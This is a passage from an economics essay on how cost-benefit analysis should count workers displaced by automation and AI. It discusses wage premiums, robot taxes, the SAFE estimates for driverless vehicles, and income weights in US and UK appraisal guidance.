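Its effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, a figure from their earlier work on robots. At that rate, automating a $50,000 job costs $35,000 and saves $15,000. The table shows how much of that saving is left for society at different premiums. The last column gives their estimates, from a model of the whole economy, of how automation changed US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1980 and 2016.

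| Old job's pay above the next-best job | Value of the worker's next job | Employer saves | Worker loses | Society gains | Estimated effect on US productivity, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $41,700 | $15,000 | $8,300 | $6,700 | +1.3 percent |
| 35 percent | $37,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 | $2,000 | +0.3 percent |
| 50 percent | $33,300 | $15,000 | $16,700 | −$1,700 | −0.5 percent |

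Without the premiums, the same machines would have raised productivity by 3 percent. At the central estimate, lost premiums cancelled about 90 percent of that gain. They also cut the gain in average wages from 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Automation lowered the wages of men without a college degree by 8 percent.

In the same model, automation raises GDP by 14.4 percent but consumption by less than half a percent, because much of the extra output is the machinery itself. GDP can therefore be a misleading measure of benefit. An analyst who starts from a GDP forecast for AI would have to subtract the extra investment before counting the rest as a gain.

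The argument depends on the wage premium staying fixed. If the worker and the employer in the $42,000 case could bargain freely, the worker would accept $41,000 rather than leave for $40,000. That is less than the machine costs, so the employer would not install it. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that such bargaining would remove the waste, but reply that automation did move workers out of high-premium jobs, so pay cannot have adjusted fully. That is fair, but partial adjustment would still make the loss smaller than their model implies.

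Two other assumptions matter as much. The estimate uses pay in the next job as the value of what the worker produces there, but if new employers underpay, society loses less than the worker does. It also applies an assumed 30 percent saving to every kind of automation, for lack of better data. If machines cut costs by 40 percent, society would keep $7,000 of a $20,000 saving at the central premium, instead of $2,000 of $15,000. So the finding that automation achieved almost nothing since 1980 depends heavily on these assumptions, much more than the finding that employers' savings overstate the gain.

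Autor and Kausik (2026) are far more optimistic in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They estimate that labour's share of income is too high to maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. But they assume a competitive economy, where no job pays a premium and the loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo measure cannot arise. Whether automation is good for the average worker therefore depends largely on how common premiums are, and the studies of displaced workers make it hard to believe that they are rare.

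In this argument, displacement is an efficiency cost. The remedy would be to keep more people in high-premium jobs by taxing automation there or subsidising employment. Cheap AI still passes the counting rule easily. If a system costing $20,000 a year replaces a worker in a $50,000 job with a 35 percent premium, the employer saves $30,000 and society gains $17,000. Systems fail the rule when they are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace.

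### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can go too far even when every worker earns exactly what they produce. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the facts that displaced workers need time to find a new occupation and that banks seldom lend to people between jobs. A displaced clerk may expect a decent income in five years but have to live on very little until then.

Suppose the clerk would give up $1,200 next year to have $1,000 now. People with savings, including the employer's owners, can earn 5 percent on their money, so they would give up $1,000 now for anything over $1,050 next year. Both sides would gain if the clerk borrowed $1,000 and repaid $1,100, but no bank offers the loan. Postponing some automation has a similar effect to the loan, because the clerk earns more now, when money is scarce, and gives something up later.

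In the model, slower automation lowers the income of workers whose occupations machines do not replace, because these workers become more productive when the work around them is automated. The government compensates them by also slowing the movement of displaced workers into their occupations, which keeps their wages higher later on. These workers end up no worse off, and the displaced workers are better off.

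This is an exception to the usual treatment of externalities that work only through prices. Dollar gains and losses cancel out, as they did with the bookkeepers' lower pay, but the displaced workers lose money at a time when they value it more than the market interest rate implies. Employers base their decisions on the interest rate, so they automate too fast.

Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation requires both obstacles. If workers could change occupation instantly, their loss would be permanent, and they would have no better years to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, or had insured themselves against the automation of their occupation, timing would not matter. Targeted payments to displaced workers would also solve the problem, so the case also depends on the government being unable to make them on a sufficient scale.

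They fitted a fuller version of the model to the United States since 1980, when 56 percent of workers were in routine occupations. Without intervention, automation in the model reaches half of its eventual extent in 16 years. The best policy extends that to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises slightly for a decade and falls to nearly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent.

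This fuller version leaves out the policy of slowing workers' moves, so it does not make everyone better off, but it does pass the potential compensation test. Beraja and Zorzi weight people's gains in a way that gives the government no reason to redistribute, so displacement again counts as an efficiency cost. A government that also cared about equality would tax automation more.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The 2022 working paper by Beraja and Zorzi reported a welfare gain of 4 percent, twenty times the published figure. In the published version, the gain stays between 0.19 and 0.29 percent under alternative assumptions, but all of them use the same model. The benefit may also be smaller for AI. Beraja and Zorzi expect robots and automated checkouts to displace people with little savings, whereas AI that handles language tends to affect better-paid workers,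 who can borrow more easily.

Employers may ignore costs other than the timing of workers' income. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), for example, each firm automates too much because other firms bear part of the loss when the workers it dismisses spend less.

### Making the change gradual

The speed of automation can matter even without a failure in the credit market. Suppose an office of 100 clerks will need only 60 once it installs new software, and 10 percent of the remaining clerks leave voluntarily each year, roughly the rate at which Americans changed occupation around 1980. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a worker laid off in good times loses $53,000, so if the office dismisses 40 clerks at once, they lose about $2.1 million in total. If the office simply stops hiring, it reaches 60 clerks in about five years without dismissing anyone.

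Waiting costs money because the office keeps paying people whose work the software could do, for a total of about 110 extra years of employment. The delay is worthwhile if the software would save less than about $19,000 a year per job. If the AI costs $42,000 a year per job, it saves $8,000, and waiting costs only $880,000. If it costs $20,000, it saves $30,000, and waiting costs $3.3 million, which is more than the layoffs cost. In a deep slump, when a layoff costs a worker nearly three times as much, waiting would be worthwhile for many more systems.

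Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, work out when a government should slow such a change. Where workers find it hard to adjust, a gradual change does less short-run harm to the people who lose from it, and a temporary tax on trade or technology can spread the change over more years. Their case is mainly distributional, unlike Beraja and Zorzi's. The tax reduces the gains from the new technology to protect people while their incomes are low.

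Such protection might lead workers to put less effort into moving, so the formulas for the best tax path account for this response, as well as for the income taxes and assistance programmes that already cushion the loss. Lehr and Restrepo applied the formulas to Chinese imports and to the automation of routine jobs in the United States. They also studied Colombia's opening to trade in 1990 and concluded that it should have been more gradual.

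Their argument does not support a permanent tax. Once workers have moved or retired, delaying automation no longer protects anyone, but the cost of using an inferior technology continues.

### Taxing robots to redistribute

In the last group of models, employers automate efficiently, but a government might still have reason to interfere because of who loses. Whether it should depends on what other ways it has to redistribute income.

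Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modelled an economy in which young people choose their skills but older routine workers can no longer switch to other work. Under the current US tax system, a sustained fall in the cost of automation can produce a massive rise in inequality. In the model, the best policy is to tax robots while these older workers are still working. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because their successors have chosen other occupations.

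In an earlier version of their paper, from 2018, Guerreiro and colleagues found that raising income tax rates and taxing robots reduced inequality only with a substantial loss of efficiency. An ideal income tax, designed for a government that can observe people's earnings but not their abilities, reduced inequality with a smaller loss. They considered that tax difficult to implement, so they also studied a simpler alternative that adds an equal payment to everybody. With that payment, it is best to tax robots only while automation is partial.

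Costinot and Werning (2022) reached a similar view from more general assumptions in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. An income tax cannot distinguish a welder who loses wages to robots from a nurse on the same salary, but a tax on robots can raise the welder's wage before income tax applies. The best robot tax depends on how much robots change the distribution of wages, which economists can estimate from studies like the one of commuting zones.

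The resulting tax is small, between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value given existing US income taxes, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, an article on the research. The tax on a $100,000 robot would be $1,000 to $3,700, which would deter only firms that were nearly indifferent about buying it. The equivalent tax on trade is between 0.03 and 0.11 percent.

Costinot and Werning add that the best tax on robots may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. A tax can only discourage further robots, so its size should depend on the harm from one more robot, however much inequality earlier robots have caused. They also conclude that technological progress is "always welcome", and that society should value it as it would if the government could redistribute perfectly.

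That result is compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation can lower productivity. An invention widens the range of things a country could produce, so a government that could regulate its use well should want it. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe what employers do with the invention when some wages are stuck above what workers could earn elsewhere. A cost-benefit analysis of AI has to predict how employers will use the technology, so it cannot rely on the technology's potential alone.

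### Ordinary taxes and insurance

Many economists would help displaced workers rather than tax robots. A robot tax makes firms produce in a more expensive way, whereas a tax on income or profits can fund the same help without distorting the choice of technology. The Advisor Perspectives editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that AI may eliminate many jobs, but it calls trying to "hold back the tide" the wrong answer, because innovation raises productivity, which makes higher living standards possible.

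The academic version of this view can be generous to workers. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* considers a government elected by a majority of workers that cares only about their welfare. Even that government does not need to change its long-run policy as technology changes. It taxes capital at a higher rate than labour and uses the difference to fund a payment to workers.

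Guerreiro and colleagues largely concede the point in principle, since they find that an ideal income tax works better than a robot tax, but they object that no government has such an income tax. Costinot and Werning allow for a flexible income tax and still find a small robot tax useful. If redistribution is the only aim, then, the case for slowing technology is weak and gets weaker as the tax system improves.

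The case for counting displacement as a welfare cost is stronger when automation is inefficient. Beraja and Zorzi's model already includes unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes, and displaced workers still run out of money. To match what slower automation does for them, the government would have to give the average displaced worker about $19,000 in wage supplements, a total of $1.1 trillion in present value. At its 2022 budget, Trade Adjustment Assistance comes to $27.6 billion in present value, about a fortieth as much.

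The trillion dollars overstates what society would lose, because most of it would pass from taxpayers to workers. But raising the money would discourage some production, and no American programme for displaced workers has been nearly that large. Slowing automation would also hurt other workers and later generations. Wage insurance for workers over 50 paid for itself, which suggests that some insurance is a better first step than any tax on machines, whether or not Beraja and Zorzi's numbers are right.

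Insurance helps less with the problem of high-premium jobs. A worker who moves from a $50,000 job to a $37,000 one and receives a cheque for the difference is fully compensated, but the machine that replaced the worker may still cost more than the labour it freed is worth. Only a change in the employer's incentives prevents that loss. The US tax code currently seems to favour investment in automation over other kinds, according to earlier research that Beraja and Zorzi cite, so they do not insist on a net tax. Governments could instead cut subsidies for a time, as South Korea did when it reduced its tax credit for automation.

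Any such policy has to identify the technology it applies to. This is easy enough for a supermarket's automated checkouts, which the Swiss canton of Geneva proposed to tax, and much harder for software that drafts letters for one employee and replaces another. Beraja and Zorzi suggest requiring firms that automate to pay severance, or raising payroll taxes on firms that lay people off. Either would make the employer bear some of the cost of displacement, and severance would also reach workers when they are least able to borrow.

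## Driverless vehicles: a benefit total that dwarfs the wage loss

Factories buy robots mainly to save wages, so the gain to society is seldom many times larger than what the workers lose. Driverless cars would also prevent crashes and free people from driving. *America's Workforce and the Self-Driving Future* (June 2018) puts the benefits at $796 billion a year by 2050 and the lost wages at $18 billion in the worst year. Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), which published the report, is a Washington group that promotes driverless vehicles partly to reduce American oil use.

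SAFE combined the work of outside economists it had paid. Montgomery (2018), in *Public and Private Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated the benefits. Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, estimated the effects on workers. Erica Groshen had headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics until 2017. The two teams did not review each other's work, and Groshen and colleagues take no position on the size of the benefits, so SAFE itself chose which benefits to set against the wage loss.

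### The $796 billion, line by line

The table gives SAFE's benefits once driverless vehicles have replaced all others. The lines add up to $795 billion because of rounding.

| Benefit | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Quality of life saved from crashes | 385 |
| Travellers' time | 153 |
| Economic costs of crashes | 118 |
| Less congestion | 71 |
| Less oil | 58 |
| Cheaper taxis | 10 |
| Total | 796 |

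The two crash lines make up almost two-thirds of the total. They start from a federal estimate that crashes in 2010 cost $242 billion in medical care, repairs, legal fees and similar expenses, or $836 billion with death, pain and lasting injury included. SAFE assumed that driverless vehicles would eliminate crashes caused by gross driver error, such as distraction, alcohol and speeding. All of these crash costs are real resource costs, and the quality-of-life part would not appear in GDP.

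The estimate of time benefits relies on the finding that an hour of driving is more burdensome than an hour of riding as a passenger. SAFE gives the example of a teacher who earns $31.51 an hour and commutes 40 minutes each way. It values the burden of each hour at 84 percent of the teacher's hourly wage when driving and 35 percent when riding, so a driverless car is worth $4,117 a year to the teacher. A lawyer who earns $59 an hour gains $5,327 a year from a commute slightly more than half as long.

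Montgomery's highest estimate of the value of travellers' time was $219 billion. Not having to drive is worth most in a traffic jam, but the estimate of congestion benefits assumes that most jams disappear, so Montgomery cut the figure by 30 percent to avoid double counting. The resulting $153 billion is what travellers would be willing to pay, before subtracting the extra price of the car.

The oil benefit is the least certain because it depends on most driverless cars being shared and electric. In Montgomery's low case, it falls from $58 billion to $13 billion. Part of it comes from a lower price for imported oil, which is a transfer from foreign producers and so counts as a gain only in a total for the United States.

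Montgomery's low case totals $275 billion. It leaves out quality-of-life benefits and values travellers' time at what car buyers said in a survey they would pay. About 45 percent of those buyers said they would pay nothing extra.

### How Groshen and colleagues modelled the wage loss

Groshen and colleagues first asked industry experts what share of each occupation's jobs would disappear once the technology was mature. The experts estimated that 40 to 45 percent of truck drivers and half of school bus drivers would still have work. Truck drivers would keep some jobs because they also load, check and deliver. The affected occupations also include insurance adjusters, car mechanics and police patrol officers, who would have fewer crashes to deal with.

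They then spread the losses over time using four adoption scenarios from SAFE, two for cars and two for trucks, and allowed for the roughly 10 percent of workers who leave these occupations each year anyway. This gave an estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 million displaced workers by 2051.

To predict what would happen to these workers, the economists used government surveys of displaced workers, which show how many are working, looking for work or doing neither in the first three years after losing a job. They assumed the group would then gradually come to resemble other workers. In the worst years, the displacement adds 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, compared with 4.9 points in the Great Recession. Adding this unemployment to the lost wages as a separate cost would count some of the same idle months twice.

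The average displaced worker loses $70,000 to $87,000 over a lifetime, for a total of $104 billion to $189 billion. These figures almost certainly include the loss to a trucker who soon finds a worse-paid job, although SAFE describes them as losses due to unemployment. The appendix to Groshen and colleagues' report reproduces Davis and von Wachter's estimates of lost earnings, which cover lower pay for many years after a layoff. Groshen and colleagues adjusted these estimates for the roughly 16 years of work that drivers have left. In a later summary, *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?*, Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues (2019) attribute the loss to "lost work hours and lower subsequent wages" and raise it to between $80,000 and $120,000 a worker.

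The $18 billion therefore seems to be the lifetime loss of everyone displaced in a single year. At $87,000 each, that is about 207,000 people. Groshen and colleagues mention a peak of about 100,000 jobs a year, which would make the loss less than $9 billion, so SAFE's figure is more pessimistic. Comparing a lifetime's loss with one year's benefits also understates the vehicles' net benefit, because the benefits recur the next year and the loss does not.

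The estimated loss per worker may be too high, because Davis and von Wachter studied long-serving workers. Truck drivers change jobs often, so many of them would have less to lose. But the estimate could be too low, because a trucker displaced in the 2040s would be competing with other truckers for whatever driving was left. Groshen and colleagues also leave out the jobs that disappear when displaced workers spend less.

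### Four million jobs

The best-known figure in this debate is much higher. *Stick Shift* (2017), a report from the think tank Center for Global Policy Solutions, estimated that a rapid transition to driverless vehicles would probably eliminate more than four million jobs. The figure counts every American who drives for a living, 4.1 million people. About 3.2 million of them drove trucks or delivery vans, 600,000 drove buses and 340,000 drove taxis or other hired cars.

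SAFE fairly objects that the figure is only a headcount. It rests on the assumptions that bus drivers only drive, that nobody retires in the meantime, and that the vehicles arrive more or less at once. The Center's researchers acknowledged the last assumption and allowed that displaced drivers might eventually find other work. The figure is an upper limit on how many drivers could lose their jobs in a sudden change, but readers have taken it as a forecast.

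The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* gives an even higher headcount of 15.5 million workers, or one in nine, in occupations that driverless vehicles could affect to some degree. Many of them, such as visiting nurses and building contractors, drive only to get to their real work and might welcome a car that drove itself.

Even if all 4.1 million drivers lost their jobs, SAFE's conclusion would hold. At $87,000 each, they would lose about $357 billion, less than half of one year's benefits at full deployment. At $260,000 each, Masur and Posner's highest estimate of the cost of a lost job, they would lose about $1.07 trillion, or 16 months of those benefits. If driverless vehicles spread fast enough to displace all the drivers at once, the benefits would also come sooner.

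*Stick Shift* is more useful for its description of the drivers. About 93 percent have no bachelor's degree, and they are more likely than other workers to belong to a union. Black, Hispanic and Native American drivers typically earn more than members of the same groups in other occupations. Some of this extra pay is probably worker rent.

### The missing line for freight

Truck drivers bear most of the job loss in SAFE's scenarios, yet the benefit table includes cheaper taxis but not cheaper freight. SAFE's chapter on benefits mentions fuel savings of up to $3.4 billion a year from trucks driving in close convoys, but gives no figure for savings on drivers' pay.

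Montgomery estimated that carriers would save $90 billion a year if convoys of five long-distance trucks needed only one driver between them, and $296 billion if no freight truck needed a driver. Including fuel savings, the range is $92 billion to $298 billion, which Montgomery describes as additional to the $796 billion. SAFE therefore counted the truckers' loss but left out the saving that causes it, although both belong in the total under the counting rule.

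But the freight figures look too high. Montgomery removed a 15 percent profit margin from the industry's revenue of $696 billion and took 44 percent of the remaining costs as labour, which gives about $260 billion, not $296 billion. SAFE counts about 2.7 million drivers of heavy trucks, light trucks and sales vans. Even if all of them earned the $44,000 that heavy-truck drivers average, their pay would total $117 billion. Benefits, payroll taxes and self-employed drivers would raise this, though hardly to $260 billion.

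The top estimate also assumes that every driver is replaced, while Groshen and colleagues expect 40 to 45 percent of truckers to keep their jobs. Under their assumption, carriers would save $36 billion to $40 billion a year in wages across the 1.5 million heavy-truck drivers, before paying for the driverless equipment.

Nearly all of the $796 billion comes from passenger travel. A country could have driverless cars and keep its truckers. Whether it should also replace the truckers depends on the additional benefit from driverless trucks, which SAFE's table is almost no help in estimating.

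Suppose a truck driver who earns $44,000 a year is replaced and loses $80,000 in present value over the remaining 16 years of work. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that equals a loss of about $7,400 a year, so the driver's next-best use of time is worth about $36,600 a year. If the driverless system costs $20,000 a year, the carrier saves $24,000 and society gains $16,600. If it costs $40,000, the carrier still saves $4,000 and will probably buy it, but society loses $3,400 unless the truck also prevents enough crashes to make up the difference. In the second case, the truck is the kind of machine Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about, one only slightly cheaper than the labour it replaces. Some driverless trucks could be of this kind even if the total benefit of driverless vehicles is large, because most of that total comes from safer cars.

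### How much would have to change

SAFE's analysis has gaps, but its conclusion is very hard to overturn for driverless vehicles as a whole. The table compares the benefits at full deployment with the wage loss in the worst year. The rows with a higher loss per worker still use the 207,000 displaced workers implied by SAFE's figure.

| Change to SAFE's sum | Benefits ($ billion) | Loss ($ billion) | Benefits as a multiple of the loss |
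|---|---|---|---|
| None | 796 | 18 | 44 |
| Leave out quality of life | 411 | 18 | 23 |
| Use Montgomery's low case | 275 | 18 | 15 |
| Add Montgomery's freight savings | 888 to 1,094 | 18 | 49 to 61 |
| Each worker loses $120,000 | 796 | 25 | 32 |
| Each worker loses $260,000 | 796 | 54 | 15 |
| Low case, and each worker loses $260,000 | 275 | 54 | 5 |

The $260,000 rows correct an imbalance in SAFE's accounting. Its biggest benefit is the value of life and health to people who would otherwise have crashed, but its figure for displaced drivers covers only their pay. An analyst who prices pain and early death for one group should do so for the other. Masur and Posner's figure includes a generous allowance for both harms to displaced workers, and the benefits are still 15 times the loss.

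The price of the vehicles could reduce the total benefit far more than the wage loss does. Americans buy about 17.5 million new cars and light trucks a year. If each cost $5,000 more because it was driverless, the extra cost would be $87.5 billion a year, almost five times the peak wage loss. In the low case, an extra cost of about $14,700 a vehicle would cancel the benefits left after subtracting the drivers' $18 billion loss. Montgomery's survey evidence suggests that few people would buy at that price. At an extra $10,000, Americans would buy about 3.8 million driverless vehicles a year.

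Slower adoption changes the ratio of benefits to lost earnings very little, because it postpones both. Using a discount rate of 3 percent a year, SAFE estimates a present value of $5.2 trillion for the benefits and $54 billion to $101 billion for the lost earnings. A one-year delay would reduce the lost earnings by at most $3 billion and the benefits by about $150 billion, which is more than SAFE's highest estimate of the total lost earnings.

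SAFE concludes that holding the technology back would be a "significant and deliberate injury to public welfare", and would rather spend some of the gains on retraining and other help for drivers. The benefit estimates support this for cars but don't settle the matter for trucks, where slower adoption would delay few of the benefits in the table. In Groshen and colleagues' simulations, fast adoption of driverless trucks raises peak unemployment about four times as much as any other scenario. Slow adoption looks better partly because the simulation ends in 2051, before some of its layoffs happen, but it also gives more drivers time to retire.

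### Safety and deployment by 2026

The assumption about safety has held up better than the timetable. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, of more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. SAFE had assumed that driverless cars would eliminate only the crashes caused mainly by distraction, alcohol or speeding, which are 56 percent of the total. If every car did as well as Waymo's, the table would understate the savings from fewer crashes.

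However, Waymo's record comes from a limited set of roads and does not show how the cars would do elsewhere. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction, and the company suspended driverless freeway trips across the country. Carscoops (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one of the two faults behind the recalls had no fix yet.

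Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week that month, or about 26 million a year. That is roughly 3 percent of the 890 million annual taxi trips that Montgomery used in 2018. In SAFE's scenarios, driverless vehicles cover 12.5 to 20 percent of all miles by 2030, which now looks out of reach. Most of the benefits depend on the share of miles that are driverless, and the congestion savings do not begin until at least a tenth of traffic is. Very little of the $796 billion has therefore been realized.

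Driverless taxis are also the one part of the forecast where people are already losing work to the technology, and their benefits can cover the wage loss without counting the rest of the total. When SAFE published its study, the United States had about 300,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs, who earned an average of around $31,700 a year by one of Montgomery's sources. If all of them were displaced and each lost one and a half to two years' pay, the range in Groshen and colleagues' 2019 summary, the loss would be $14 billion to $19 billion. Cheaper fares, at $10 billion a year, would cover that in about two years. This assumes, as Montgomery does, that keeping driverless taxis busier pays for their extra cost, which the companies that run them have yet to demonstrate on a national scale.

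## Income weights: the 2023 US guidance and a model of AI pricing

The calculation for driverless taxis counted a dollar of drivers' lost pay the same as a dollar saved by passengers. If a driver loses $10,000 and 1,000 passengers save $10 each, the total does not change, although the driver may have to move house and the passengers may barely notice. Distributional weights make a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it. The US government gave its agencies a formula for such weights in November 2023 and withdrew it 15 months later. Weights raise the measured cost of displacing a poorly paid worker and lower it for a well-paid one, and AI can do some of the work of both.

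### What an extra dollar is worth

People generally buy food and shelter before holidays, so an extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing the more money that person already has. Economists describe how fast its value falls with a number called the elasticity of marginal utility, *ε*. If a person's income is 1 percent higher, an extra dollar is worth about *ε* percent less. When *ε* is the same at every income, the value of an extra dollar to someone with income *y* is proportional to 1 ÷ *y*^*ε*. Dividing that by its value to someone on the median income, *m*, gives the weight:

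weight = (*m* ÷ *y*)^*ε*

If *ε* is 0, every weight is 1, which is Harberger's rule that a dollar counts the same whoever has it. If *ε* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The US guidance set *ε* at 1.4. A dollar lost by a household on half the median income then counts as about $2.64 (2^1.4), and one lost by a household on twice the median counts as about 38 cents (0.5^1.4). The table uses a median household income of $75,000, roughly the US figure when the guidance came out.

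| Household income | Weight if *ε* = 1.0 | Weight if *ε* = 1.4 | Weight if *ε* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37,500 | 2.00 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| $50,000 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $150,000 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Suppose the displaced taxi drivers live in households with half the median income and their passengers in households with the median income. Under the US weights, the drivers' loss of $14 billion to $19 billion counts as $37 billion to $50 billion. Cheaper fares worth $10 billion a year would then take about four to five years to offset the loss, instead of about two.

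These weights are for small changes in income, but a layoff is a large change, and each further dollar lost is worth more than the one before. If a household with an income of $75,000 loses half of it, weighting each dollar lost separately makes the $37,500 loss count as about $60,000. If that money goes to thousands of customers who also have incomes of $75,000, a few dollars each, their gain counts as only $37,500. So weights can raise the cost of displacement even when the losers start out no poorer than the winners. An analyst who applies a single weight, based on income before the layoff, would miss this.

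### The 2023 circular

OMB published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, which replaced the 2003 circular, that November. Using the weights was optional. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that an agency that used them still had to show the traditional estimate, in which all dollars count the same. The agency could treat the weighted estimate as its main one unless it was less informative about welfare than the traditional one. OMB based the 1.4 on a survey of the research and allowed agencies to choose a different number for a particular rule.

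OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) also changed how agencies account for transfers, and its examples of transfers included payments between employers and employees. An agency could leave both the gain and the loss out of its costs and benefits, or count the gain as a benefit and the loss as a cost. Counting only one would make the net benefit wrong. An agency using income weights had to count both, because they no longer cancel when a worker's dollar and a shareholder's dollar have different weights.

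Deaths were an exception to the weights because OMB assumed that people's willingness to pay to reduce their own risk of dying rises with income at the same rate as the weights fall. The two effects cancel, so every life counts the same. A layoff's effect on mortality would have had the same value for a cashier and an executive, though their lost pay would have been weighted differently. The Vanderbilt economist W. Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, disputes the assumption. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), he cites several US estimates of around 0.5 or 0.6 for the rate at which willingness to pay rises with income, though one is 1.4.

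The circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. At the end of January 2025 the White House ordered it revoked, and OMB rescinded it in February. Agencies had little time to use the weights, so the dispute over them is mostly about principle. Viscusi thinks a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked the circular too.

### The British approach

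The United Kingdom has kept distributional weights in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current edition of the government's guidance on appraising its own proposals. Dan Corry, a policy analyst who welcomes the new edition, reports in *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* (2026) that it steers officials more strongly towards using weights where they are relevant. But London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026* describes the edition as restating the importance of distributional analysis without major new guidance on it.

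The previous edition, from 2022, set *ε* at 1.3 for distributional weights, which gives a weight of about 2.5 at half the median income and 0.41 at twice the median. HM Treasury also uses *ε* for discounting. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets it at 1.0 there, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Cordes explains that the UK discount rate of 3.5 percent is 1.5 percent for impatience plus 1.0 times expected growth of 2 percent a year.

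The growth part of the discount rate is already a kind of income weight. People in 2056 will probably be richer than people today, so a pound will matter less to them, and the Treasury counts it for less. Someone who accepts that reasoning between generations needs a reason to reject it between a cashier and a surgeon alive today. At *ε* = 1.4, the same formula would give a discount rate of 4.3 percent.

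### One hundred jobs, weighted

To add income weights to the counting rule, let *a* be the weight of the people who receive the company's saving and *b* the weight of the displaced workers. As before, *W* is the old wage bill, *C* is the cost of the AI system and *V* is the value of what the workers do next.

weighted gain = *a* × (*W − C*) − *b* × (*W − V*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the wage cancels out and the gain is *V − C*. If they differ, the wage remains in the formula, so the size of the gain depends on how the company, its customers and its workers share it.

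In the example of the 100 workers who move from $50,000 jobs to $40,000 jobs, the company saves $3 million a year and the workers lose $1 million, so society gains $2 million. The table gives the weighted gain at *ε* = 1.4, treating each change as small.

| Income of the displaced workers' households | Saving goes to customers on $75,000 | Saving goes to shareholders on $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1.24 million | −$1.00 million |
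| $75,000 | $2.00 million | −$0.24 million |
| $200,000 | $2.75 million | $0.51 million |

The same layoffs can pass or fail depending on whether competition forces the company to cut its prices. They fail whenever a loser's dollar counts more than three times as much as a winner's. At *ε* = 1.4, this happens when the winners' incomes are more than 2.2 times the losers'. In the bottom left cell, where the displaced workers are well off and ordinary customers get the saving, the weighted gain is larger than the unweighted gain.

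Analysts seldom know who ends up gaining or losing money. OMB gave the example of a manufacturer that may pass higher costs on to customers, owners or workers. Cordes considers this a formidable problem and wants OMB to give agencies more guidance on it. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) proposes that agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of rule.

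### Should a total include weights?

Supporters of income weights consider it a mistake to leave them out. EPI, a left-leaning Washington think tank, says much cost-benefit analysis has "a clear empirical flaw" because it ignores that an extra dollar is worth less as income rises. Equitable Growth (2023) points to a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The analysis of that proposal recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from recipients to the federal government, outside the main comparison of costs and benefits. With weights, the recipients' loss would have been larger than the taxpayers' gain.

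Harberger objects that income weights justify very wasteful ways of helping people. At *ε* = 1.4, a dollar for a household on half the median income counts seven times as much as a dollar for one on twice the median. A programme that takes a dollar from the richer household would pass a cost-benefit test even if 85 cents of it were lost on the way to the poorer one. Similarly, if the winners' weight is a seventh of the losers', replacing the 100 workers fails the test even when the AI system is free, because their $10,000 loss counts as $70,000 against a saving of $50,000. Few people would reject a free machine on those grounds if there were any reasonable way to compensate the workers. According to Viscusi, all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, including Harberger, agreed that the new circular departed from generally accepted economics.

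Many economists would leave redistribution to taxes, for the same reason they oppose taxing robots. A government can tax some of the gain from a technology and pay the people who lose from it, without giving up the technology's output. But taxes also discourage some work and investment, and the payments may replace little of the loss, as happened to workers hurt by Chinese imports.

The economist Nathaniel Hendren based income weights on what it costs the government to get a dollar to people at each income through the tax system, allowing for how they change their work and earnings in response. Using US tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimated that a dollar of benefit to the poor should count for roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich, because the government could turn $1 for the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. This method avoids comparing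 one person's happiness with another's, the difficulty that led Kaldor to the compensation test. It is also close to what Hicks wanted, since it includes the cost of the compensation.

Hendren's weights change the result much less often. At a ratio of 2, each worker's $10,000 loss counts as $20,000, so replacing the worker passes the cost-benefit test if the AI system costs less than $30,000 a year per worker. Without weights, the limit is $40,000 a year.

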